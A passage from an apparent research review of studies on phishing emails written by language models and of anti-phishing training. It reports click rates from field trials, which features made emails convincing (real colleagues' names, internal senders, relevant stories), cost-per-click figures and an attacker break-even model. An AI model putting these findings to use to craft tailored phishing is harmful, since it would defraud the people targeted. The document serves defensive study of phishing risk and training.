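The rise in ratings is real but small. Level 4 scored about 7.6 points above level 1, while ratings within each level had a standard deviation of around 30 points. People's stated intention to click did not clearly differ between level 1 and levels 2 and 3, but the odds of their saying they would click were 2.3 times as high at level 4 as at level 1 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.4). That ratio comes from a model that accounts for some people being more willing to click than others. The raw percentages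 give a ratio of about 1.6.

Mentioning a real colleague may account for much of the jump. When a named sender mentioned the participant's real colleague, 47.3% said they would open the link, compared with 35.1% for other named senders and 31.0% for a department or organisation. But all 300 emails in the first group were at level 4, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the colleague from that of the shared project or other details. The model never posed as the colleague, so the experiment does not cover a message like the one to Marta, which pretends to come from Ruth.

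Tailoring also affected the people who would not click. About half of them chose to investigate at every level, but the share who would report the email fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, and the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Across all emails, including those whose link the participant would open, reports fell from about 25 per 100 to 16. Deleting an email protects only the person who deletes it. In Distler's study, those who fell for the message told nobody.

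### What still made people suspicious

Francia and colleagues also asked participants to explain what was convincing and unconvincing about the emails they had ranked highest and lowest. The researchers sorted 701 usable answers by theme and by whether each theme had made the email more or less convincing.

| Theme | Mentions | Share that counted against the email |
|---|---|---|
| Communication channel | 62 | 93.5% |
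| Requested action | 161 | 76.4% |
| Sender | 145 | 57.9% |
| Tone and style | 326 | 53.4% |
| Urgency | 82 | 47.6% |
| Personal details | 329 | 33.1% |
| Benefits and rewards | 95 | 24.2% |

Urgency made the emails more convincing slightly more often than it made them less convincing, though it is a common item on official lists of warning signs. For some participants, a deadline made the request seem more real. Rewards also mostly made the emails more convincing, and one participant wrote that a $100 gift card "added a sense of legitimacy and motivation". Lists of warning signs usually include offers that are too good to be true, but a modest reward from an employer is ordinary.

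Personal details helped about twice as often as they hurt, provided they were accurate. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, which were not part of the participant's job. Another mentioned an events team that did not exist. Some details were too vague to be useful, such as a mention of a conference with no specifics.

The request itself was a much stronger warning, especially when the email asked for passwords, sensitive documents or a check of account details. Some participants also distrusted routine requests that fell outside their normal duties. This distrust is useful because phishing always involves a request. However, the participants already knew that each request was fraudulent, and legitimate employers also ask for documents and account checks.

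In 58 of 62 mentions of the channel, participants counted it against the email. One would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an emailed link, and another would have expected a phone call. Francia and colleagues suggest that a model may lack information about which channel a given workplace uses for a given request. Such habits are rarely public, so a stranger has trouble copying them. But only 9% of the answers mentioned the channel. A course could teach people to ask whether such a request would normally come by email, but this check gives no protection when it would.

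The participants supplied the personal details themselves, so these were more accurate than most of what a stranger could find. But the model had to fit every detail into a short email, whereas an attacker could choose the ones that sounded natural. At most levels, participants would have clicked on four in ten emails or fewer, but they saw no legitimate mail to compare this with. A rating of 64 would be more alarming if the same people rated their manager's real emails 66 than if they rated them 95. Francia and colleagues left out legitimate mail because real workplace messages would have raised privacy problems, and invented ones might not have resembled anyone's normal mail.

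Almost all participants (93%) were somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing. Neither that confidence nor their previous experience of phishing reliably predicted their answers.

### Messages built from Instagram accounts

Real attackers have to find details about their targets themselves. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) randomly selected 200 public Instagram accounts and collected up to 20 recent posts from each. They had five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, write 17,916 phishing emails from this material, but sent none of them.

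Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person to tailor a message. Each new post added less information than the one before, and by the tenth the gain was close to zero.

Very little of that information reached the emails, however. A typical profile contained eight or nine distinct names of people, organisations, places and the like, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them invented. Only one or two details, such as a musical hobby or a recent trip, came from the target's real life. An email can therefore mention somebody's hobby even if the program that wrote it had almost no other information about that person. If the invented details include claims about the target's life that the target can check, the target may notice something false, as the worker without lesson plans did.

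To compare these emails with real attacks, the researchers took 6,000 messages from a reporting database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Language models classed 3,937 of them as spear phishing. Panels of three models then judged whether each email in both sets had certain qualities. On a sample of 150 generated emails, the panels agreed with human raters 98% of the time. They found personal details in 75–92% of the generated emails, depending on which model had written them, and in 8.6% of the real ones. They judged the sender credible in 57–88% of the generated emails and 15.4% of the real ones.

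The real emails are a weak standard of comparison. The researchers defined spear phishing as targeted and personalised, but the panels found no personal details in more than nine in ten of the emails in that category. Most were probably ordinary mass phishing with a plausible story. The comparison shows that models with access to a profile write better messages than the phishing that people commonly report, but it does not show whether they write better messages than a skilled human who has studied the target.

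The study also had 70 people rate the suspiciousness of a sample of emails on a scale from 1 to 5, and did not tell them that it concerned AI. Half saw three generated emails and the other half saw three real phishing emails. Everyone also saw two harmless emails from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

| Group | Phishing emails | Harmless emails | Difference |
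|---|---|---|---|
| Saw AI-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Saw real phishing from the database | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

People who saw the older kind of phishing could easily tell it from harmless mail. Those who saw the AI-written kind found it slightly less suspicious than harmless mail, a difference of −0.36. The large contrast between the groups is convincing. The claim that AI-written phishing looks less suspicious than harmless mail is weaker, because the reported test compared the two groups' differences with each other and did not test whether −0.36 differed from zero.

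The design also removed evidence a real recipient would have. Participants saw screenshots without links or personal identifiers, and the emails were about strangers' lives, so nobody could notice that a trip had never taken place or that a friend would never write that way. The Enron emails had the same problem, since half of someone else's office conversation from around 2000 can easily seem strange. The study therefore measured how well people can judge wording alone, where, according to the theory, a fluent attacker should do best.

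Among the AI-written emails, those that participants found more personal also seemed less suspicious to them (rank correlation −0.49). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. Threats, romantic approaches and offers of an exchange drew the most suspicion, and messages that followed up on something the target had done drew some of the least.

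### Sorting phishing from legitimate mail

Suspicion ratings give neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. For those, participants have to sort phishing from legitimate mail.

In *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services that sell access to language models, people judged 30 phishing emails written by these services, 30 phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5, and 30 harmless Enron emails. They recognised 78% of the machine-written phishing and 69% of the older phishing. About three-quarters of the machine-written emails made urgent attempts to obtain personal information, which may have made them easier to spot. The paper reports 39.2% for harmless mail, but its wording leaves unclear whether participants wrongly flagged that share or correctly cleared it, so it provides no usable false-alarm rate. The study is mainly of historical interest, because its emails came from the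 first generation of these services.

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) invented an energy company called Nebulon and had ChatGPT 5.2 write pairs of emails on the same workplace subject, one legitimate and one phishing. Both emails therefore shared the model's habits of style. Thirty people took a short course on nine signs of phishing, with a quiz, and then sorted the emails. Across 4,380 judgements, they identified 74.7% of the phishing emails and mistook 11.2% of the legitimate ones for phishing.

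Those results are better than the ones Canfield and colleagues obtained with phishing from public archives, where the rates were 58% and 24%. In signal detection terms, *d′* was about 1.9 instead of 0.9, with a similar tendency to trust the emails. Because of how Winokur and colleagues made their emails, however, the results do not show that AI-written phishing is easy to recognise after a little training.

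The researchers deliberately put warning signs in the phishing emails. Urgent language appeared in 62% of the phishing emails and 10% of the legitimate ones, an external sender in 74% and 18%, and a request for personal information in 32% and 6.5%. Some phishing emails also had imitation web addresses or disguised file types, which the course had just covered. When a phishing email seemed too similar to its legitimate counterpart, the researchers edited it or had the model write it again. Before analysing the results, they also discarded 23 emails, 15 of them phishing, for reasons that included plausible-looking senders and links. This probably removed some of the hardest cases.

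In their experiment, Winokur and colleagues counted how many of six tells each email contained: links, attachments, generic greetings, urgency, external senders and requests for personal information. Each additional tell raised participants' odds of catching a phishing email by about 46% and lowered their odds of recognizing a legitimate one by 32%. People who rely on tells will therefore miss more phishing if it contains fewer of them, and wrongly suspect more legitimate mail if it contains more. Participants caught three-quarters of the phishing emails even though these contained few grammatical errors.

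The participants also didn't use all the available evidence. A standard machine-learning program given only the sender, subject and text sorted 96% of the emails correctly, compared with 82% for the participants. The program was trained on other emails in the same small collection, so it may have picked up patterns found only in that collection. Even so, the emails that fooled people were not all identical to legitimate mail.

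If one email in 1,000 were phishing, people with these scores would still distrust about 150 legitimate emails for each phishing email they caught.

### Knowing that it is a test

In all of these experiments, participants knew that they were judging emails, and most knew or could guess that some were fraudulent. Phishing made up all of the messages in the experiment by Francia and colleagues, three in five in the Instagram study and about half in the Nebulon test. Wash's experts had to notice several odd details before they thought of phishing. A test question that asks whether an email is phishing suggests the possibility to participants, so these experiments probably overstate how often people would become suspicious at work.

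The bias may differ between emails. A reminder to be suspicious helps most when there is something to find, such as a strange address or a request that makes no sense. It helps less with the note from "Ruth", where a careful reading of the text finds nothing suspicious. A test could therefore exaggerate the difference between crude and tailored phishing, because some people who recognise the crude email in a test would click it in a hurry at work.

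Missing context has the opposite effect. Participants in the Instagram and Nebulon studies had no history with the supposed senders and could not ask them in person. They therefore lacked some of the knowledge that Wash and colleagues consider most valuable, such as whether the email was expected. The main advantage of the experiment by Francia and colleagues is that participants received messages about their own jobs, but the researchers had to give up the comparison with legitimate mail.

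In *SoK*, a review of 56 studies of phishing written by language models, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that user studies often measure only whether people find an email credible, think it is phishing, or think an AI wrote it. None of these judgements shows what the person would do. Someone can correctly guess that an AI wrote an email and still trust it, since many honest senders now use AI too. Some people also recognise phishing and open the link anyway out of curiosity. In the experiment by Francia and colleagues, participants chose to open the link for 36.9% of emails that they knew to be simulated phishing. They made that choice on a survey page, where it had no consequences. In a real inbox, some of the same people would have ignored the email, and others would have clicked before considering whether it was convincing.

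## Field experiments that send tailored phishing to real inboxes

In field experiments, researchers send harmless phishing emails to people at work and record who clicks. They usually report the click rate, the share of delivered emails whose link the recipient clicked. In the largest field trial of tailored phishing, the click rate was about 10%. That is far below the 43% in the survey by Francia and colleagues, which is the share of the most detailed emails whose link participants said they would open.

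Czybik and colleagues ran that trial at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. The 7,741 participants were researchers, administrators, technicians and student workers, and none could opt out. Software searched the web for their email addresses and found public information about 4,010 participants. For 3,310 of these, language models condensed the search results into a profile, picked a plausible sender from a list of invented ones, and wrote an email. Most of the emails were about university business, such as conference invitations, seminars and offers to collaborate.

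The researchers used small models that they could run on their own hardware: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 with 14 billion each. All three came out between September 2024 and January 2025. Privacy rules barred the researchers from sending the staff's data to commercial services, and they reasoned that a careful criminal would avoid those services too.

A senior researcher who knew phishing well wrote emails by hand for another 100 people with public information. The researcher had the same information and list of senders as the models, and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing per person. Everybody else received one of two generic emails. One, written by a person, asked for a new password for the university's file-sharing service. The other, written by GPT-4o, invited staff to a two-minute survey about internal communications.

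| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. As a share of delivered emails, like the other figures, it is 10.4%.

The automated emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The handwritten ones took nearly 12 hours of expert time, or about half an hour per click. Hazell's estimate of the cost of tailoring therefore holds for emails sent to real people.

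The models' emails were still clearly worse than the expert's, even though both started from the same information. With only 99 handwritten emails, the expert's true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%. Czybik and colleagues treat the handwritten emails as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That seems too cautious, because a better model could write better emails than someone with two minutes to write. In a small side trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models had.

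Only 19 of the people who clicked completed a questionnaire afterwards, so their answers are weak evidence. Those who had received tailored emails written by a model reported little pressure and said they had clicked mainly out of interest.

The university's spam filter flagged 1 of 3,949 messages, but the researchers had put their sending server on the filter's list of trusted senders so that every email would arrive. It is unclear how many of its usual checks the filter still applied, so the figure is a poor guide to how it would treat the same emails from an unknown server. Czybik and colleagues add that the senders' names would have exposed the campaign, since thousands of emails shared a dozen invented senders. The university could have noticed this pattern, which was not visible from any single inbox.

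### What "almost triples" compares

According to the paper's abstract, tailoring by language models "almost triples" the click rate, but the ratio behind that phrase, 2.74, compares all tailored mail, including the 99 handwritten emails, with all generic mail. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the authors work, opens its summary, *AI Goes Phishing*, by calling the tailored emails three times as effective, but later gives a factor of 2.4.

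Both ratios compare different kinds of people. Tailoring requires public information, so tailored emails went only to people with a public footprint, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without one. People without a footprint, who may include more staff who rarely read their email and more unused accounts, clicked on 3.6% of generic emails, compared with 5.9% for people with one.

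The researchers had foreseen this problem, so they sorted the people with footprints into three groups by profile length and sent generic mail to 200 randomly chosen people in each group. The appendix gives the clicks for every group, which allows a fairer comparison. The table combines the results for the two generic emails.

| Public footprint | Tailored by models | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
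| None found | – | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | – |
| Small | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Large | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All with a footprint | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Among comparable people, tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. Only 32 people in the comparison group clicked, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5. Tailoring clearly increased clicks, but 2.74 is outside that range.

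The paper's chart splits the comparison groups further by which generic email they received. That leaves about 100 people in each subgroup, and the results become erratic. In the group with small footprints, 7.6% clicked on the survey invitation and 3.3% on the password email, but these percentages represent seven and three people.

Even in the fairer comparison, the emails differed in subject matter as well as tailoring. The tailored emails offered conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones asked for a password change or a survey response. Some staff may also have recognised the password email, because it closely resembled two that the university had used for training in 2024, which had drawn click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the researchers would have had to send the same invitation with and without the personal details.

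BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the models were weak and the staff had received both training and a warning. A week before the first phishing email, a notice had told everyone to expect an exercise and delete anything suspicious. Without the notice, more people would probably have clicked. But it presumably discouraged clicks on generic emails too, so the ratio of clicks on tailored emails to clicks on generic ones could have been larger or smaller without it.

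### Why people with the largest footprints clicked least

At Braunschweig, the people with the most information online clicked on tailored emails half as often as everyone else, although one might expect them to be the easiest to fool. They clicked on tailored emails barely more often than on generic ones.

Czybik and colleagues blame how the models handled the material. They compared the words in the search results, profiles and finished emails, and concluded that models given little material stuck closely to the few facts they had, while models given a lot paraphrased more and drifted off the subject, which made the emails less concrete.

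Their measurements only modestly support this explanation. The typical email reused 18% of the words in a small or medium profile and 17% of those in a large one. Because large profiles are longer, emails based on them reused more words than emails based on small ones, and probably contained at least as much about the recipient. The researchers also checked how many of a profile's most frequent words were among the email's most frequent words. This overlap was very low in 70% of the emails to people with large footprints, compared with 65% for small footprints and 62% for medium ones. Differences this small seem unlikely to halve a click rate.

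If the explanation is right, the problem should lessen as models get better at picking out the important detail in a long text. The 99 human-written emails were too few to split into groups, so they could not show whether people make better use of a large footprint than models do.

People with long public records may also be warier in general, since at a university they are probably professors and senior researchers. The generic emails suggest otherwise, but only weakly, because the numbers are small. If these people were half as likely as the others to click on anything, five or six of the 183 in the comparison group should have clicked, and ten did.

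They could still be wary of this particular kind of email. A professor probably receives invitations to obscure conferences every week, many flattering and most junk, and may have stopped opening them. An administrator who rarely gets one may be curious. This would explain why the people with large footprints ignored the tailored emails but treated the generic ones much as others did. The researchers could not test this idea because they had no data on people's jobs.

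This is compatible with the higher ratings that Francia and colleagues found for more detailed emails, because each of their participants judged every level of detail. More detail can make an email more convincing to a given person even if people with the most information about them online are harder to convince. An experiment could test this by taking people with large footprints and randomly varying how much information the model gets about them. Without such a test, the Braunschweig result offers little support for the advice to trim one's footprint, since people with small footprints clicked as often as those with medium ones.

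### Volunteers who clicked half the time

Heiding and colleagues got much higher click rates in a 2024 experiment with 101 students and other people connected with universities. They recruited the volunteers with flyers and emails, offered them $5 each, and asked for their affiliation and field. The volunteers agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" but did not know that these would be phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

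The control group received an email about a paid research workshop, adapted from real spam, and 12% clicked. The expert group received an email that the researchers had written using published advice on persuasion. It appeared to come from an eminent academic offering a place on a research project, with a deadline, and 54% clicked. For the third group, GPT-4o researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email, without human help, and the click rate was again 54%. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but a person checked them and corrected some, and 56% clicked.

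The trial shows convincingly that emails written for their readers do better than adapted spam, since 14 people clicked in the automated group and three in the control group. The evidence that the model was as good as the experts is much weaker. In a group this small, an observed click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 71%, and the trial could have missed a 25-point difference between the model and the experts in either direction.

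The expert email was also a weaker comparison than its name suggests, because everyone in the group received the same text apart from the recipient's name. One good story for a narrow audience therefore did as well as individual research on each target, although Heiding and colleagues expect a single story to fail with a more varied audience.

In 11 of the 24 copies, a formatting mistake extended the link over the next 25 words. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The numbers are too small to show that the mistake increased clicks, but only one participant mentioned it, even though it was obvious.

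When asked to explain their decisions, about 40% of the people in the two automated groups said the personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% of the expert group and nobody in the control group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's unfamiliar domain.

The emails in this trial went through the recipients' normal filters, unlike those at Braunschweig, which were exempt. In pilot tests, the filters blocked several old phishing emails because of their wording but none of the AI-written ones, though there were only about 50 of those.

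### How 10% and 54% can both be right

The two trials differed in almost every respect that affects clicking.

| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 7,741 university staff who could not opt out | 101 volunteers from universities |
| What the researchers told them | Phishing is coming, so delete suspicious mail | Targeted marketing emails are coming |
| Starting information | Email address | Affiliation and field, from the volunteers |
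| Models | Small open models from 2024–25 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024 |
| Clicks on email tailored by models | 10% | 54% |
| Clicks on email by an expert | 24%, written for each person | 54%, one text for all |
| Clicks on comparison email | 6% (people with footprints) | 12% |

Expectations probably account for much of the gap. The volunteers had signed up for targeted emails, so an email that mentioned their research interests was what they had agreed to receive. The staff had just read a notice about phishing. In signal detection terms, the notice would shift the staff's threshold towards suspicion, and signing up would shift the volunteers' threshold towards trust, before either group read the emails.

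Tailored emails were also easier to write for the volunteers. They had told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, so the software could find the right person even when the name was common. Most could plausibly welcome an offer of research work, while the Braunschweig staff included technicians and administrators.

Better models explain part of the difference. The expert at Braunschweig tailored every email and still got only 24%, so if the small models had written as well as the expert, a gap of about 30 points would have remained. That gap would have to come from the recipients, the warning and the subject matter.

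The trials' results on the effect of tailoring are compatible, even though their overall click rates differ. Tailored emails drew 4.7 times as many clicks as the control email among the volunteers and 1.8 times as many as generic mail at Braunschweig. But only three people in the control group clicked, so the ratio among the volunteers could be as low as 1.5.

Volunteers clicked even more often in an earlier experiment that Heiding ran with other colleagues. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), which had 112 participants, the click rate was 19–28% for ordinary phishing, 30–44% for GPT-4's emails, and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set method. At Braunschweig, the small models' emails trailed the expert's by a similar margin.

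Commercial tests suggest that models have since caught up. According to SecurityWeek, Hoxhunt found that AI-written spear phishing was 31% less effective than its human experts' in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells phishing training and gains from alarming results, so its figures deserve some caution. IBM also found people ahead in a 2023 test, with a 14% click rate against 11% for the model. Today's models are far stronger than any of these, so the expert's 24% is a better guess than 10% at what an automated campaign could now achieve against staff who have had a warning.

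The difference affects an attacker's profits. Heiding and colleagues estimated how many people an attacker must target before an automated system pays for itself. They assumed the system costs $16,120 to build, each email costs 5 cents plus a minute of work at the global average wage, and each successful fraud brings in $136. No good figures exist for the share of clicks that end in a loss, so they borrowed three conversion rates from marketing. The last column uses the same formula with the Braunschweig click rate.

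| Share of clicks that earn money | Targets needed at a 54% click rate | Targets needed at a 10.4% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | about 2,800 | about 15,700 |
| 2.35% | about 9,900 | about 66,000 |
| 0.6% | about 46,000 | never breaks even |

In the bottom right corner, each email earns about 8.5 cents and costs slightly more. Removing the minute of human work would make the attack profitable again, but it still looks much less profitable at the lower click rate. The result also depends heavily on what happens after the click, which neither trial measured.

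### When the sender looks genuine

In both trials the phishing came from outside the recipients' organisations, and volunteers distrusted the sender more often than any other feature of the emails. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) removed that clue in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually from an account that the attacker has taken over. With the security team of a large American public university, the researchers sent 9,129 staff and student workers one email each that appeared to come from an internal address. The emails bypassed the university's filters.

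The researchers used three stories. In one, the recipient's own supervisor asked for information about professional development. In another, the university wrote from an official address to offer reservations for solar eclipse glasses, at a time when it was planning eclipse events. In the last, an unknown colleague offered a remote job, as in the most common kind of phishing at that university. GPT-4 wrote one version of each email, and a communications professional wrote the other from the same instructions. The researchers then slightly adjusted the human versions to match the model's in sender, subject and urgency.

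| Story | Clicked, human version | Clicked, GPT-4 version | Entered data, human version | Entered data, GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The story mattered far more than who wrote the email. People clicked on the supervisor's request more than four times as often as on the job offer, whether GPT-4 or the professional wrote it. GPT-4 did better than the professional only with the eclipse email. Each wrote only one version of that email, so the difference may reflect those two texts more than any general advantage.

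None of the emails was tailored as the Braunschweig ones were. The supervisor's request needed only one personal fact, the name of the recipient's boss, which the university publishes in its directory. This fits Francia and colleagues' finding that emails mentioning a real colleague were the most tempting, and suggests that knowing one relationship may help an attacker more than a long profile. Relevance also worked against the attacker. Among people who supervised others, only 3 of 444 clicked on the job offer, but 62 of 452 clicked on the eclipse email.

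Of the 463 people who entered data on the fake page, 34 answered a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the influence of the internal address at 4.8, confidence in the sender at 4.5, relevance at 4.4 and urgency at 3.4. All but one said they had examined the email before responding. Many had checked the sender's address and the wording, and some had looked for spelling mistakes. Training recommends these checks, but here they revealed nothing suspicious. Some also mentioned that the link led to a domain associated with the university.

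The answers come from a small group of volunteers, who may have wanted to appear careful. But according to those answers, people checked for the signs of phishing they knew and concluded that the email was safe, which the click rates alone could not show. The university had trained its staff every year, sent them simulated phishing every month, and warned them every week about signs such as urgency and odd grammar. Of its 201 IT and information security staff, 13.4% clicked, slightly above the average of 11.5%.

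Some recipients had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day, which the researchers could not have known. An email about a common workplace matter sent to 3,000 people will reach a few of them at the right moment, and to them it will seem better informed than anything a model could have written from public sources. An attacker with a long list of addresses therefore gets some of the benefit of tailoring by luck.

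### What a click rate counts

Click rates vary too widely for a single figure to mean much. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 simulated phishing emails that 19,341 employees received between 2016 and 2020, before fluent language models were available. The average click rate was 12.5%, higher than the rate for tailored emails at Braunschweig. Czybik and colleagues report that Marie Weinz and colleagues sent emails written by language models to staff at several organisations in 2025 and saw click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Those emails were fixed templates with no personal tailoring, and they did better than traditional phishing emails in some cases but not others.

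The recipients account for some of this variation. In the 2016 to 2020 data, people who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Two organisations with different shares of habitual clickers will therefore get different click rates from identical emails. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) also found substantial differences between industries and between the stories used in the emails.

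When a trial sends only one text per condition, as with the eclipse emails, researchers cannot tell whether a feature of the email or something else about that text caused the result. Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) used a better design at a German university hospital with 7,044 email accounts. They sent 12 emails that combined several features in a planned pattern, so that each feature appeared in many different texts and its effect could be estimated separately. Nobody has yet used this design to test emails tailored by a strong language model.

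People who do not click have not necessarily recognised the phishing. At the American university, 38% of those who received the supervisor's request never opened it. The click rate was 21.5% among all recipients but 35% among those who opened the email. The 90% of the Braunschweig staff who did not click on their tailored email include people who were on holiday, who skipped it, or who had no interest in the conference. Reporting an email is better evidence that someone recognised the fraud, and employees reported only 5.6% of the emails in the 2016–2020 data. The share of phishing emails that people recognised in these trials could therefore be far lower than the click rates suggest.

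None of the trials tracked what people did with legitimate mail, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The Braunschweig staff had instructions to delete anything suspicious, and some of them must have received real conference invitations during the same two weeks, but nobody counted how many of those they deleted.

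## Trials of training that teaches people to spot phishing

All the staff at Braunschweig had received phishing training before the tailored emails reached them, so that trial could not show whether the training had helped. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to send the same emails to trained people and similar untrained people, and compare how they respond.

Employers train staff in two main ways. Annual training takes every employee through videos and quizzes about security, often because a regulator or an insurer expects it. Embedded training puts the lesson behind the link in a simulated phishing email, so only people who click get it. The theory is that people learn best right after an error.

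### Eight months at a hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied both kinds of training at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Their data covered 19,789 employees, each of whom received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months between January and October 2023. The study used ten different emails, taken from templates by the training company Proofpoint.

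The hospital assigned employees at random to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only a "page not found" error. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson: a page of general tips, an interactive exercise with questions about a sample email, or a version of one of these built around the email they had just clicked. The tailored page of tips taught people very directly what to look for, by reproducing that email and highlighting its warning signs in red.

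Across the ten emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). Training did reduce clicking, but the choice of email mattered far more. The table lists six of the ten emails.

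| Subject of the email | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

No type of lesson did best on every email. After the first month, 10% of the staff had clicked at least once, and by the end of the eight months 56% had, so many people who ignored the early emails clicked on later ones.

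If an employer without a control group sent the vacation notice in January and the password email in June, it would see its click rate fall from 31% to 2% and might wrongly credit the training.

The annual course was compulsory, so Ho and colleagues could not withhold it and instead checked whether people who had taken it recently clicked less. Staff who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as staff who were overdue to repeat it. A benefit that never faded would produce the same result, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

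Proofpoint, whose platform the hospital used for embedded training, responded that the weak results were unsurprising because people forget most of what they learn within a month. The company has an interest in the matter, and it attributed the 1.7-point figure to the annual course, although Ho and colleagues had measured it for embedded training. Forgetting also fits the annual data poorly, because people who had just finished the course did not click less than everyone else.

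### Lessons that people close at once

Most people hardly looked at the lessons. Depending on the type of lesson, 37% to 51% of the training sessions were recorded as lasting zero seconds, though in some of these the browser may have blocked the timer. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people reached the end and pressed the completion button in only 24%.

The trained groups clicked 15,332 times in total, which implies about 3,700 completed lessons among nearly 16,000 people. Even if no one completed more than one lesson, more than three-quarters of them never finished any in eight months. People completed their first lesson about as often as later ones (23% against 24%), so boredom with repetition does not explain the low completion rate.

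People who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had received such lessons without finishing one. For someone with a 12% chance of clicking, that means a reduction to about 10%.

Selection could explain this result, since people who finish optional lessons may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues answer that if carefulness were the whole explanation, people who finished the plain pages of tips should have improved too, and they did not. That is some evidence against selection, but it does not rule it out. Finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing a page of tips took only a scroll and a click, so the exercise was a stricter test of who was conscientious. Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

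### A trial in which trained staff clicked more

An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that embedded training did harm. Over 15 months, the researchers sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees at a large company whose staff included office workers, shop assistants and logistics teams. Half of the employees saw a training page, which they did not have to read, if they entered a password or enabled a malicious file, and the other half saw nothing.

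The group with the training page clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of emails), and the group without it clicked 3,087 times (about 5.2%). The difference was larger for the harmful step after the click, with 2,730 cases against 2,155. The company had assigned people at random and the groups were large, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a questionnaire, 43% of respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page was a security system that had stopped a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

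In a second trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three simulated phishing emails within six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. The table shows the results for people who failed at least once, in the four most relevant groups, each of 127 to 151 people.

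| What people received after failing | Clicked two emails | Clicked all three | Gave a password twice | Gave a password all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson at once | 33.1% | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson offered the next day | 31.5% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email, with no lesson | 26.5% | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning email told people that they had failed a test and that another failure would mean compulsory training, but it gave no advice on recognising phishing. It reduced clicks more than the immediate lesson did and reduced password entries about as much. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit of embedded training comes from the periodic reminder and that the content adds little.

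However, the employee's manager received a copy of the warning, and that threat may explain part of the warning's effect. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a reminder without it. The immediate lesson's advantage over no treatment also rests on small numbers. It comes mainly from people who gave away a password all three times, about ten in the untreated group and one in the lesson group.

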